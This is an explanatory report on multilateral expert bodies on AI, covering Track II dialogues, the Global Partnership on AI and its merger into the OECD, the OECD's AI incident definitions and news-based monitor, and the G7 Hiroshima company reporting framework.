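# Multilateral expert bodies on AI: joint research, unofficial dialogue and information sharing

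## What expert bodies do, and how they differ from regulators

Multilateral expert bodies on artificial intelligence are groups of specialists from several countries who study AI, give advice on it or discuss its risks, either in a standing institution or at recurring meetings. Some work for governments. The UN General Assembly has appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a network of AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) runs joint tests. Others have no official standing, such as the meetings at which retired officials and academics from the United States and China discuss military AI. None of these bodies can make rules that bind states or companies.

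Regulators can impose binding rules, which expert bodies cannot. Cooperation across borders counts as formal regulatory coordination when the authorities involved have legal powers and the result changes what companies or states must do. In a well-known case from banking, central bankers from the Group of Ten countries agreed in Basel in 1988 on a minimum level of capital for international banks, and national authorities then imposed that minimum on the banks they supervised. If a panel of economists had recommended the same minimum, banks would not have had to follow it.

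### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks into "tracks" by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, while Track II talks are unofficial ones among experts and former officials, who cannot commit their governments. In May 2024, Americans and Chinese held both kinds of talks on AI. Envoys met in Geneva for the two governments' first official dialogue on the subject. At the same time, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, specialists from both countries met in Thailand to work on standards for testing military AI. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

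Track 1.5 dialogues bring together serving officials, usually in a private capacity, and outside experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, cites the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which two American policy institutes ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. Active officials and military officers took part alongside retired officials and think-tank researchers. It is open to question how far a serving officer can act in a private capacity, and IGCC's *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*, an account of a similar forum, describes the officials as only "nominally" unofficial.

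Writers define Track II differently. *Regional security dialogues in Europe and in Asia*, a scholarly study, includes talks that officials attend in an unofficial capacity, which most practitioners would call Track 1.5. Peter Jones, who has run India-Pakistan dialogues, finds in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that no definition by type of participant covers everything called Track II. A meeting's list of participants is therefore a better guide to its importance than its label.

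The term "Track Two" dates from the Cold War. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter administration halted cultural and educational exchanges with Moscow. In 1980 about 40 people who disliked the loss of contact spent a week at the Esalen Institute in California. One of them was Joseph Montville, a Middle East specialist at the State Department. Montville recalls in *Track II Diplomacy* that he told the others his own work was Track One diplomacy and theirs was Track Two. The phrase reached print in *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (1981), which Montville wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson for the magazine *Foreign Policy*.

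Montville's use of psychiatry was deliberate. In a later and fuller definition, he argued that leaders must look strong and wary in front of an enemy, which keeps them from exploring compromises. Private citizens face less of this pressure, so they can look for solutions out of public view and without bargaining, though he insisted that their talks were no substitute for official ones. The AI dialogues have kept the format but much less of the psychology. The group in Thailand, for example, met to finish a technical document.

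Many such meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London international affairs institute that devised it. The institute adopted the Rule in 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, an event guide from the research organisation Resources for the Future. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else present. A participant can report that someone at the meeting thought a certain safety test worthless, but not that the speaker came from the Chinese defence ministry or Google. Organisers who want stricter confidentiality can hold the meeting off the record.

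The Rule makes a dialogue harder to judge from outside, because the summary doesn't show whether a well-placed adviser raised an idea on instructions or an academic came up with it independently.

### Research, dialogue and warning

Expert bodies on AI coordinate research, hold informal dialogue and share information, and one body may do more than one of these. Each activity could change policy in a different way.

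Coordinated research can change policy by giving governments common measurements. Suppose two governments both want to restrict models that could help someone build a biological weapon. They need to test which models those are, but the results depend on how the testers phrase the questions, how many attempts they allow and how they score the replies, so two competent laboratories can get different results from the same model. If their scientists agree on the procedure first, a score from one country means the same thing in the other, and a law or an agreement can refer to it. Research on expert influence offers some support for this. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) lists respected quantitative data among the conditions under which earlier scholars found experts persuasive. A shared test removes one obstacle for governments that already want restrictions,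 but it does not create the will to impose them.

Informal dialogue produces ideas that a government can adopt or disown, which is why it can let former officials try out proposals. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, recalls in his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he more than once instructed his officials to tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with some private initiative. He worried that such talks would confuse others about the US position. After he left office and joined a few of them, he changed his mind and came to value a setting in which people could explore an idea "without committing anyone to anything".

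Before a government can adopt an idea, someone has to take it to an official. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, calls this "transfer" and lists confidential briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles among the means. The best-known case it cites is the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as unofficial (Track II) talks and ended as official (Track I) ones.

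The US-China group that met in Thailand is a smaller example of the same process. Its members had earlier played through a scenario in which one fictional country's weapon kills another's pilot because of a faulty algorithm, not a commander's decision. They concluded that nobody would believe that explanation. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the exercise moved the Chinese side from general principles to detail, and the group went on to draft standards for testing such systems and investigating accidents. The American members met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to do so again afterwards. One participant also credited Track II talks with getting AI onto the agenda of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023. That may well be right, but the participant was anonymous and had an interest in making the claim, and readers can't check it from the account.

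Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) notes that some governments also accuse unofficial dialogues of intruding on official policy-making, the same worry Shultz had earlier.

Sharing information can give countries earlier warning. If a model in one country helps an attacker break into a power grid, officials elsewhere would want to know before the same model, or a similar one, is used against their own grid. Track I channels, which run directly between governments, give the fastest warning. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Expert bodies give slower warning, through incident records, test results and research reviews, but they can warn many countries at once and often do so publicly.

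Warning others carries a risk that the other kinds of work mostly avoid, because a detailed account of how a system failed may also show a rival how capable it is. The participants know this. The former US official assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would carry the message faster.

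### When governments listen

All of these routes end with an official who takes advice. The standard account of why officials take it comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members of such a network share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy project.

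Experts influence policy mainly through their causal beliefs. Officials facing a new and complicated problem may not know what causes it or even what outcome would serve their country. They turn to experts, who explain the causes and likely consequences and so help the government decide what its interests are. Some experts take posts in ministries or international secretariats, where their view can become routine. Ideas also spread between countries through journals and conferences, so several governments may adopt compatible policies without one forcing the others. In one case from the same special issue, which Cross summarises, specialists persuaded governments to include services in world trade negotiations when officials did not yet speak of services as trade.

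By this definition, some expert bodies on AI may not be epistemic communities. A panel whose members come from many countries and disagree about what makes AI dangerous has expertise but lacks shared causal beliefs. Cross hypothesizes that cohesive groups are more persuasive. If so, a deliberately diverse panel would be less persuasive, even if its diversity gave it more legitimacy.

The usual objection is that governments listen to experts only when they already agree with them. Haas himself reports much of the evidence for this. Studies of American science policy had found that scientists had only slight and short-lived influence. Early work on technical cooperation between states found that governments protected their autonomy as much there as in security matters. According to one school of thought he describes, leaders will accept technical advice only where it serves goals they already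 had. Cross discusses critics who go further, including Ronald Krebs, who asks whether experts might simply reflect the strategic interests of their home countries. This concern is most serious where governments choose the members.

Haas replies that a leader who is uncertain which policy is in her interest cannot pick advice to match it, and that experts hired to justify a decision may end up steering it. AI is new and confusing enough for this argument to apply. But Haas also admits that officials can cite uncertainty as a reason to watch and wait.

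A match between a panel's advice and a later policy is weak evidence of the panel's influence, because the government may have favoured the policy all along. Better evidence would be a government that changed its position after receiving the advice, or a difference between countries where the experts were active and countries where they were not. Haas and his colleagues made comparisons of this sort. Several of the studies in Cross's survey found that experts were more persuasive early on, when they shape the terms of a debate, than at the moment of decision. An expert body might therefore have influenced the vocabulary of a negotiation without having any detectable effect on its result.

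### What regulators have that expert bodies lack

Regulatory coordination depends far less on persuasion, because the participants hold powers of their own. The typical differences are these.

| | Expert body | Formal regulatory coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A government's commission, or the members' own initiative, to study, advise or talk | Laws that empower each authority to make or enforce rules |
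| Membership | Scientists and former officials, sometimes with serving officials in a private capacity | Public authorities, through staff who speak for them |
| Legal effect | None, unless a government or company acts on the result | Authorities put the result into rules or decisions |
| Confidentiality | Participants agree on it, often under the Chatham House Rule; assessments are usually public | Legal duties protect company secrets and require publication of final rules |
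| Accountability | To whoever appoints or funds the experts, and to their professional peers | To courts, legislatures and ministers |

Many regulators can demand documents from a company and punish a refusal, whereas an expert body sees what companies and governments choose to show it. Haas points out that when a policy fails, the officials who adopted it can blame the experts who recommended it, even though the experts had no power to adopt it.

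The distinction between expert bodies and regulators is not always sharp. Cross cites research on the International Conference on Harmonisation, which sets standards for medicines, as an example of specialists drafting rules that are more or less finished law by the time they reach legislators. The closest case in AI is the European Union's scientific panel. Its independent experts cannot fine anyone, but they can send formal alerts to the regulator that enforces the AI Act, which can issue fines.

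Titles and founding statements rarely settle where a given body stands, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

- Who appoints the experts? A government that picks its own nationals may get its own views back, while a private convener may gather people to whom no government listens.
- Who sets the agenda? Hosts and funders can keep a subject off the table, and military AI is an obvious candidate.
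- What do the participants exchange? Test results and incident reports give others something to check, which a joint statement of concern does not.
- Who can act on the result? There should be a nameable office, company or legislature, and some way for the result to get there.

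## The Global Partnership on AI and its merger with the OECD

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an expert body that 14 countries and the European Union launched in June 2020. It initially ran its own research projects, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, provided its secretariat. In July 2024 the members merged GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. The merged body kept the GPAI name and now has 46 member countries plus the EU.

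### A climate panel for AI

Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and the French president Emmanuel Macron proposed the body in June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they called for an international study group that could become "a global point of reference" for research on AI. By December the study group was called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It was modelled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review climate research for governments.

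The Prime Minister of Canada published a broad mandate for the panel. Members could ask for reports and assessments, and the panel would carry out analysis to "guide AI policy development" and the responsible adoption of AI.

The other six G7 countries backed the plan, but the United States refused to join. Lynne Parker, deputy chief technology officer at the White House, told WIRED (2020) that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and might hold back the technology. She also expected it to duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, argued that western countries needed common rules to avoid a Chinese model in which the state uses AI to control people.

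The US government changed its position in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of AI, according to the Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel*. He added that American negotiators had worked hard to make clear that GPAI would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body". This is hard to reconcile with the Canadian mandate of 2018, and members and experts continued to disagree about it for as long as GPAI was independent.

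Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary on what went wrong with GPAI, attributes the change of name to US membership, saying that the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But WIRED was already using the new name in January 2020, four months before the US joined. If the American objection was the reason, Canada and France changed the name to persuade the US to join.

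GPAI also resembled the IPCC less than its old name had suggested. It set out to run its own research and pilot projects, whereas the IPCC reviews research that others have published. GPAI never produced a regular assessment of the state of AI science, a job that later went to the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel.

### Ministers, working groups and centres

A council of ministers headed GPAI, with a steering committee below it. Its experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and met together once a year. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer, co-chaired the group on responsible AI.

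Two national centres organised the experts' work. One in Montreal, now called CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and one in Paris, at the French computer science institute Inria, supported the other two groups. Canada promised up to C$15 million over five years, but at the launch nobody had announced what the other 14 members would pay, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo, at its communications research institute NICT.

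By 2024 GPAI had 29 members, among them Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings calls this growth its most demonstrable success.

### One project, from recommender systems to the AI Act

GPAI started its Social Media Governance project in 2020, as part of its first round of projects. Social media companies use recommender systems, algorithms that choose what each user sees. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these algorithms lead people towards harmful material, because the companies hold the data. The project team looked for ways for governments to safely put an agreed set of questions to the companies and obtain measurements. According to GPAI's *Social Media Governance*, the team worked alongside the Christchurch Call, a campaign by governments and technology companies against terrorist content online.

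After ChatGPT appeared, the team turned to the problem of detecting AI-generated content. In 2023 Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed a legal requirement in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. Any organisation that develops a general-purpose generative model for public use would have to supply a reliable tool for detecting the model's output as a condition of release. Developers are in the best position to do this because they can build a hidden mark into the output or keep a record of it, while everyone else has to guess from the style. Bengio and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, were among the 12 signatories.

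Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. In 2026 the EU added a code of practice that spells out how, and Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) finds that the code gives sensible answers to several open questions. Alistair Knott, who co-led the project, has also lectured on the Act. His *Detecting AI-generated content* covers its provisions on detection and those of Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked.

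It is plausible that EU lawmakers used the team's idea, but the evidence is mostly that the Act resembles it. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, already required people to disclose deepfakes, so the EU was moving in this direction before the article appeared. Governments also listened to Bengio and Russell independently of GPAI.

The team continued its work and piloted a way to crowdsource labels for training hate-speech classifiers, using political posts in India. In a later paper, Knott and fellow researchers argued that media and web search companies should have a duty to use detectors once reliable ones exist. Ten months after the merger, the OECD published *Social Media Governance project* (2025), a report on the project's 2024 work.

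### Why GPAI struggled

A proposal for new legislation was very close to the policymaking that Kratsios had ruled out. Brookings regards confusion about GPAI's mandate as perhaps its most basic problem. Experts joined expecting to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. The US and some large European governments insisted from the start that making policy was the job of officials, who already met at the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to build practical tools for carrying out policies that governments had chosen. According to Brookings, experts became frustrated and GPAI produced few useful results.

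Both readings had official backing. The 2018 mandate promised policy guidance, and at the 2019 G7 summit France still spoke of a long-term role in proposing guidelines for AI. The founders then accepted a narrower role to win US support, but did not settle what this meant for the people they were recruiting.

GPAI also had too little reliable funding. To attract members, the founders led them to expect minimal, voluntary or in-kind contributions. Members that wanted to pay for the working groups had difficulty doing so, because a government can rarely give money to another government's research centre. Staff turnover was high. Brookings estimates that any new international body needs at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

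Brookings gives no calculation for that figure, but GPAI's known income makes it plausible that it was short of money. Canada's pledge came to C$3 million a year, less than half of the lower figure. By 2024 members were contributing €54,000 each to the secretariat, which would have raised about €1.6 million a year if all 29 had paid.

Canada and France also kept a great deal of control, because their centres oversaw the working groups, which did nearly all of the substantive work. Other members saw the two founders in charge and felt little ownership of the partnership, and experts elsewhere, including those at the OECD, had no clear way to contribute. The arrangement was partly practical, though, since the two governments also paid for the centres they ran.

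The commentary isn't neutral, because Andrew Wyckoff, who co-wrote it, was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation for more than a decade. According to his Brookings profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*, he oversaw the creation of the OECD's AI working party and hosted several bodies, including GPAI. The commentary's contrast between GPAI's thin output and the OECD's "proven track record" is therefore partly praise for his own former department, and its confident forecast that the merger would solve GPAI's problems deserves less weight. Its account of the mandate dispute is more reliable, because the Canadian mandate and Kratsios's statement support it.

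### The case for independence

Leaving the OECD was a serious option. In New Delhi in December 2023, ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". The *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration* (GPAI, 2024), which announced the merger, refers to that promise.

The pledge came just as GPAI's hosting arrangement was running out. According to the concept note *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024), the agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old agreement by six months and formed a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting solution. In March 2024 the group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or combine with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. The executive council chose to combine.

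The concept note does not name the supporters of an outside secretariat or give their reasons. India, which chaired GPAI that year, had ambitions that would have suited a more independent body. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), citing government insiders, reported that India wanted GPAI to become the leading authority on AI, including its regulation, and to reduce the dominance of EU countries by admitting more of the Global South. It described plans for 65 members by the following February, but a year after that date there were 46 countries.

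The merger reduced the share of members from outside the OECD, the countries India wanted to strengthen. Before it, six of GPAI's 29 members were from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Afterwards there were still six, among 44 countries. In return, they got some protection, because all members take part on an equal footing and decisions need consensus, so any one member can block a decision. The annual fee for countries that don't already pay into the OECD's budget also fell from €54,000 to €20,000.

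Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) described the reorganisation more bluntly than the official announcements did, saying it made GPAI "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which outsiders could give their views on policy. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told the outlet that the change gave the work "an institutional home" and made it cheaper for developing countries to take part.

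In early June the executive council approved the plan only on condition that the secretariat clarify the centres' role, which suggests that at least one council member wanted to protect them. Each centre eventually got a seat on the new steering group and observer status in the plenary, the main decision-making meeting. The centres may also run projects outside the official work programme under a separate "affiliated" brand if members get three weeks to comment, but these projects get no money from the common budget.

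The members kept arguing about the partnership's identity after the merger. The *GPAI Belgrade Ministerial Declaration* (GPAI, 2024), issued at their next summit in December 2024, stated that the official name was GPAI "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". One participant at that meeting suggested mentioning UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which the New Delhi text had reaffirmed five months earlier. The chair replied that members were not fully aligned on it, according to the *GPAI Council Record Summary* (GPAI, 2025). The declaration left out the recommendation but kept the reference to the OECD's own AI principles.

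### The merged body

GPAI's experts joined the OECD, which already had a Working Party on AI Governance, made up mostly of national officials, and an informal Network of Experts that advised it. Governments nominate members of the network, as do four groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. The OECD secretariat then adds people to balance disciplines, regions and gender.

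The network's predecessor, a first group of experts, had more visible influence than anything GPAI did. Between 2018 and early 2019 it developed the proposal behind the OECD AI Principles, which OECD countries adopted in May 2019 and the G20 drew on a month later. Governments had asked for that text and had a procedure for adopting it, neither of which was true of the detection rule the social media team proposed.

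The merged community has over 500 specialists, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, although the three centres' page gives the figure as "240+". The specialists work in topic groups. The group on AI futures met in November 2024 to discuss a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, a survey on thresholds for advanced systems, and project ideas for 2025, according to the OECD's summary of the meeting (OECD, 2025).

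Governments decide what the partnership publishes. For a typical report, the secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the steering group, then to the plenary, which includes every member. The secretariat then writes the full text in consultation with the experts and returns it to the plenary for approval. The chairs of the expert groups can speak in the plenary but have no say in its decisions. Because the plenary works by consensus, a single government can prevent a report from being published under the GPAI name. Ministers meet separately, as the council, to give general direction.

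This largely settles the mandate dispute in the governments' favour. Experts can now help to shape policy, as many of them had wanted, but as advisers to officials who control the result. In exchange, they have direct access to the people who draft OECD recommendations, which GPAI's old working groups lacked.

### Work since the merger

Slovakia planned a partnership summit in Bratislava for November 2025, with a ministerial council meeting, according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). But the latest declaration listed in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* is still the one from Belgrade in December 2024. When ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, the co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, issued a summary under their own names.

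In that summary, GPAI (2026) listed the main projects under way. Several provide governments with information, including a database of national AI policies and new live data on computing capacity and AI investment. Staff and experts are also studying AI agents and the effects of AI on agriculture, and writing a policy toolkit with countries outside the partnership. GPAI also supports a scheme under which companies report on their own safety practices.

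It is hard to say how much of this the merger made possible. The OECD launched its online AI policy observatory in 2020 and was tracking national policies well before GPAI's experts arrived. The database where governments can look up each other's AI laws carries GPAI's name, but the OECD would probably have built it without the merger.

The three centres continue the hands-on work of the old GPAI. According to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, they are supporting nine projects in 2026. One pairs expert mentors with teams building responsible AI products and recruited its third group in 2025. Another helps public bodies share their data safely and will hold workshops for member governments. A network of laboratories studying AI in the workplace published a survey of its field in 2025 and plans joint research. A newer project aims to build data sets and models for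 languages and cultures that existing AI serves poorly. The centres mostly report activities like these, and it is less clear which governments have changed anything as a result.

National governments still pay for the centres, and this affects what they work on. In May 2026 CEIMIA led a workshop in Brazil at which 75 experts and officials from over fifteen countries looked for new project ideas. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes the centre as a "neutral broker". According to the same press release, the workshop's topics reflected Canadian priorities, and CEIMIA's director says the centre intends to align its future work with Canada's national AI strategy.

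Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026. New members must show that they actively promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and existing members must approve them by consensus. In 2020 Kratsios justified American membership by the need for shared democratic principles. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so its admission makes it harder to describe GPAI as a group of democracies, though it also brings in a country that is investing heavily in AI.

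## OECD work on AI incidents and company reporting

The OECD gathers records, mostly from the news, of AI incidents, which are events in which AI has caused harm. It also publishes reports in which companies describe how they manage the risks of their own systems. Nobody has to contribute to either collection, and the OECD does not check whether the contents are true.

### Defining an incident

In January 2023 the OECD formally set up a group within its expert network to develop a common way of reporting AI incidents. Officials from the European Commission, the White House and the US standards agency NIST co-chaired it with a researcher from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Its members included national officials, academics, nonprofit staff and employees of companies such as IBM.

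The group first needed shared terms. If one country logs a chatbot's libel as an incident and another logs only injuries, their totals aren't comparable. The OECD surveyed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws to see how they described harm. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and national officials deliberated for over 18 months before the definitions came out in May 2024.

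Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
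- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses count as hazards. A serious incident involves a death or similarly grave harm, and a disaster is a serious incident that may exceed a community's ability to cope.

These definitions are broad. A developer that infringes copyright while training a model has caused an incident before anyone uses the model. Damage to a company's reputation also counts, as harm to property. The word "plausibly" is a bigger problem, because nearly every warning about AI describes a harm that could plausibly happen. Each country may also decide what is serious. This probably made the text easier for governments to accept, but it means that two countries can use the same definitions and get different counts.

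### A monitor that reads the news

The group also started the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public website that tracks cases every day. Since November 2024 language models have done most of the sorting. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
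2. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles, which the software chooses by the ranking of their outlets.
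5. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,500 entries, which the OECD concedes are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards. The monitor has no record of cases that journalists don't hear about, such as an algorithm wrongly cutting off someone's benefits. Cases involving celebrities get plenty of coverage. The entries for 1 December 2026 include fake romantic photos of two South Korean actors and a fake image of an Egyptian actress in poor health.

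Some of that day's other entries are plainly wrong. The monitor recorded a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network as an incident with actual harm. It also merged the test with a real breach of Canadian government systems, which had its own entry as well. It logged a forecast that AI could cause asset prices to collapse and a plan to put a data centre into orbit as hazards. The monitor can also duplicate cases, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a case that returns to the news at trial may count twice.

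The totals are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring press attention instead. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. But a share could fall because there were fewer accidents or because editors lost interest. The monitor is more useful as a library of cases. An official drafting rules on deepfake fraud can find dozens of examples from other countries in an afternoon. Because the monitor contains only what newspapers have already printed, it can't give her early warning the way the planned US-China alert channel might.

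### The common reporting format

A standard form that anyone could submit would reduce the dependence on journalists. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) proposed one in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They started from 88 possible fields, taken from the monitor, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the OECD's portal on product recalls and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 that they thought necessary to fill gaps. GPAI's members approved the form in December 2024.

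The resulting 29 fields, only seven of which are mandatory, fall into eight groups. Nine fields identify the event, the system and the person reporting, and four describe the harm. Three cover the people, rights and principles affected, and four cover the economic setting. One covers training data, three cover the AI model, and two cover the system's task and autonomy. The last three are for other information, such as what the company did about the problem.

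The OECD's own example of an incident, in OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, is a fraud in which a woman came to believe that she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt. She sent the fraudsters €830,000. An official who reported the case might complete the main fields like this:

| Field | Mandatory? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Romance fraud using a fake Brad Pitt |
| Description | Yes | Fraudsters used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to win a woman's trust, then asked for money |
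| Link between AI and the incident | Yes | Intentional misuse |
| Submitter | Yes | Government official |
| Supporting material | Yes | Press reports |
| Severity | Yes | Incident, or serious incident |
| Type of harm | Yes | Economic; psychological |
| Amount of harm | No | €830,000 |
| People affected | No | Consumer |
| Task of the AI system | No | Content generation |
| Name and version of the system | No | Unknown |
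| Developer or deployer | No | Unknown |

Officials in different countries could reasonably disagree about the severity field, because a loss of €830,000 ruins most people but is small beside the infrastructure failures in the same category. The two unknowns matter more, because a regulator trying to prevent the next fraud would need to know whose software produced the videos and whether its safeguards failed. The victim can't provide this information, and the form is valid without it.

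This leniency is sensible because a long compulsory form would put off the public. National authorities may make more fields mandatory, and Perset and colleagues accept that these authorities may want extra detail from companies with privileged access. The format's designers planned to test it by opening the monitor to outside submissions, but the OECD still lists that process as under development in its account of its method. For now, language models fill in some of the fields from news stories.

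### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 has tried to get companies to publish some of the information about their AI systems that journalists don't have. Its Hiroshima AI Process, launched under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, and the OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025.

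The first version of the reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Companies explained how they assess risks, secure their systems, inform users, assign responsibility and handle incidents, label AI-generated content, fund safety research, and try to benefit society. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

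The OECD's public list has 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to the end of November. At least 15 organisations reported in both years, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and xAI are not on the list. Chinese developers are not eligible, because a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has endorsed the OECD's AI principles. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had supplied none the year before. A host government's encouragement seems to matter a good deal.

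The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* gave a fairly positive account of the first 20 reports. It noted that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical marks such as watermarks. Several participants found that writing the report had improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, which they thought would penalise honesty.

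Bogen and colleagues were more critical, although they are sympathetic to the project. One of them is a former US ambassador to the OECD, and another, Elham Tabassi, co-chaired its incidents group. They read 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages and found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the best-known model developers gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policy documents instead. The wording of the questions contributed to these problems, since many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how.

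The OECD released version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI, uses a simpler layout for small firms, and covers AI agents (OECD, 2026). These changes should make the reports easier to compare. At the launch, 55 organisations had pledged to use it. By the end of November, about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list, but Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that did not.

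Verification remains a problem in version 2.0 of the reporting framework. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that a company is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They can delist a company whose conduct contradicts its report, but they do not assess the substance of what it submits.

Political support is also uneven. On 29 May the G7 digital ministers commended the new version and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform". Less than three weeks later the G7 leaders met at Évian with the heads of several AI companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

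### Does voluntary reporting inform policy?

The OECD says that its collections of AI incidents and company reports help policymakers, but there is little evidence so far that either has changed a policy. The clearest effect of the Hiroshima reports was on the questionnaire. In 2025, companies asked for questions suited to their role, and they got them in 2026. Bogen and colleagues advised governments to consider using the reports in procurement, and thought developers needed to know whether policymakers used their answers. Both points suggest that governments were not yet relying on the reports.

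In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had by then submitted Hiroshima reports, which include a section on incident management. Either those reports contained no such framework or the institute missed it.

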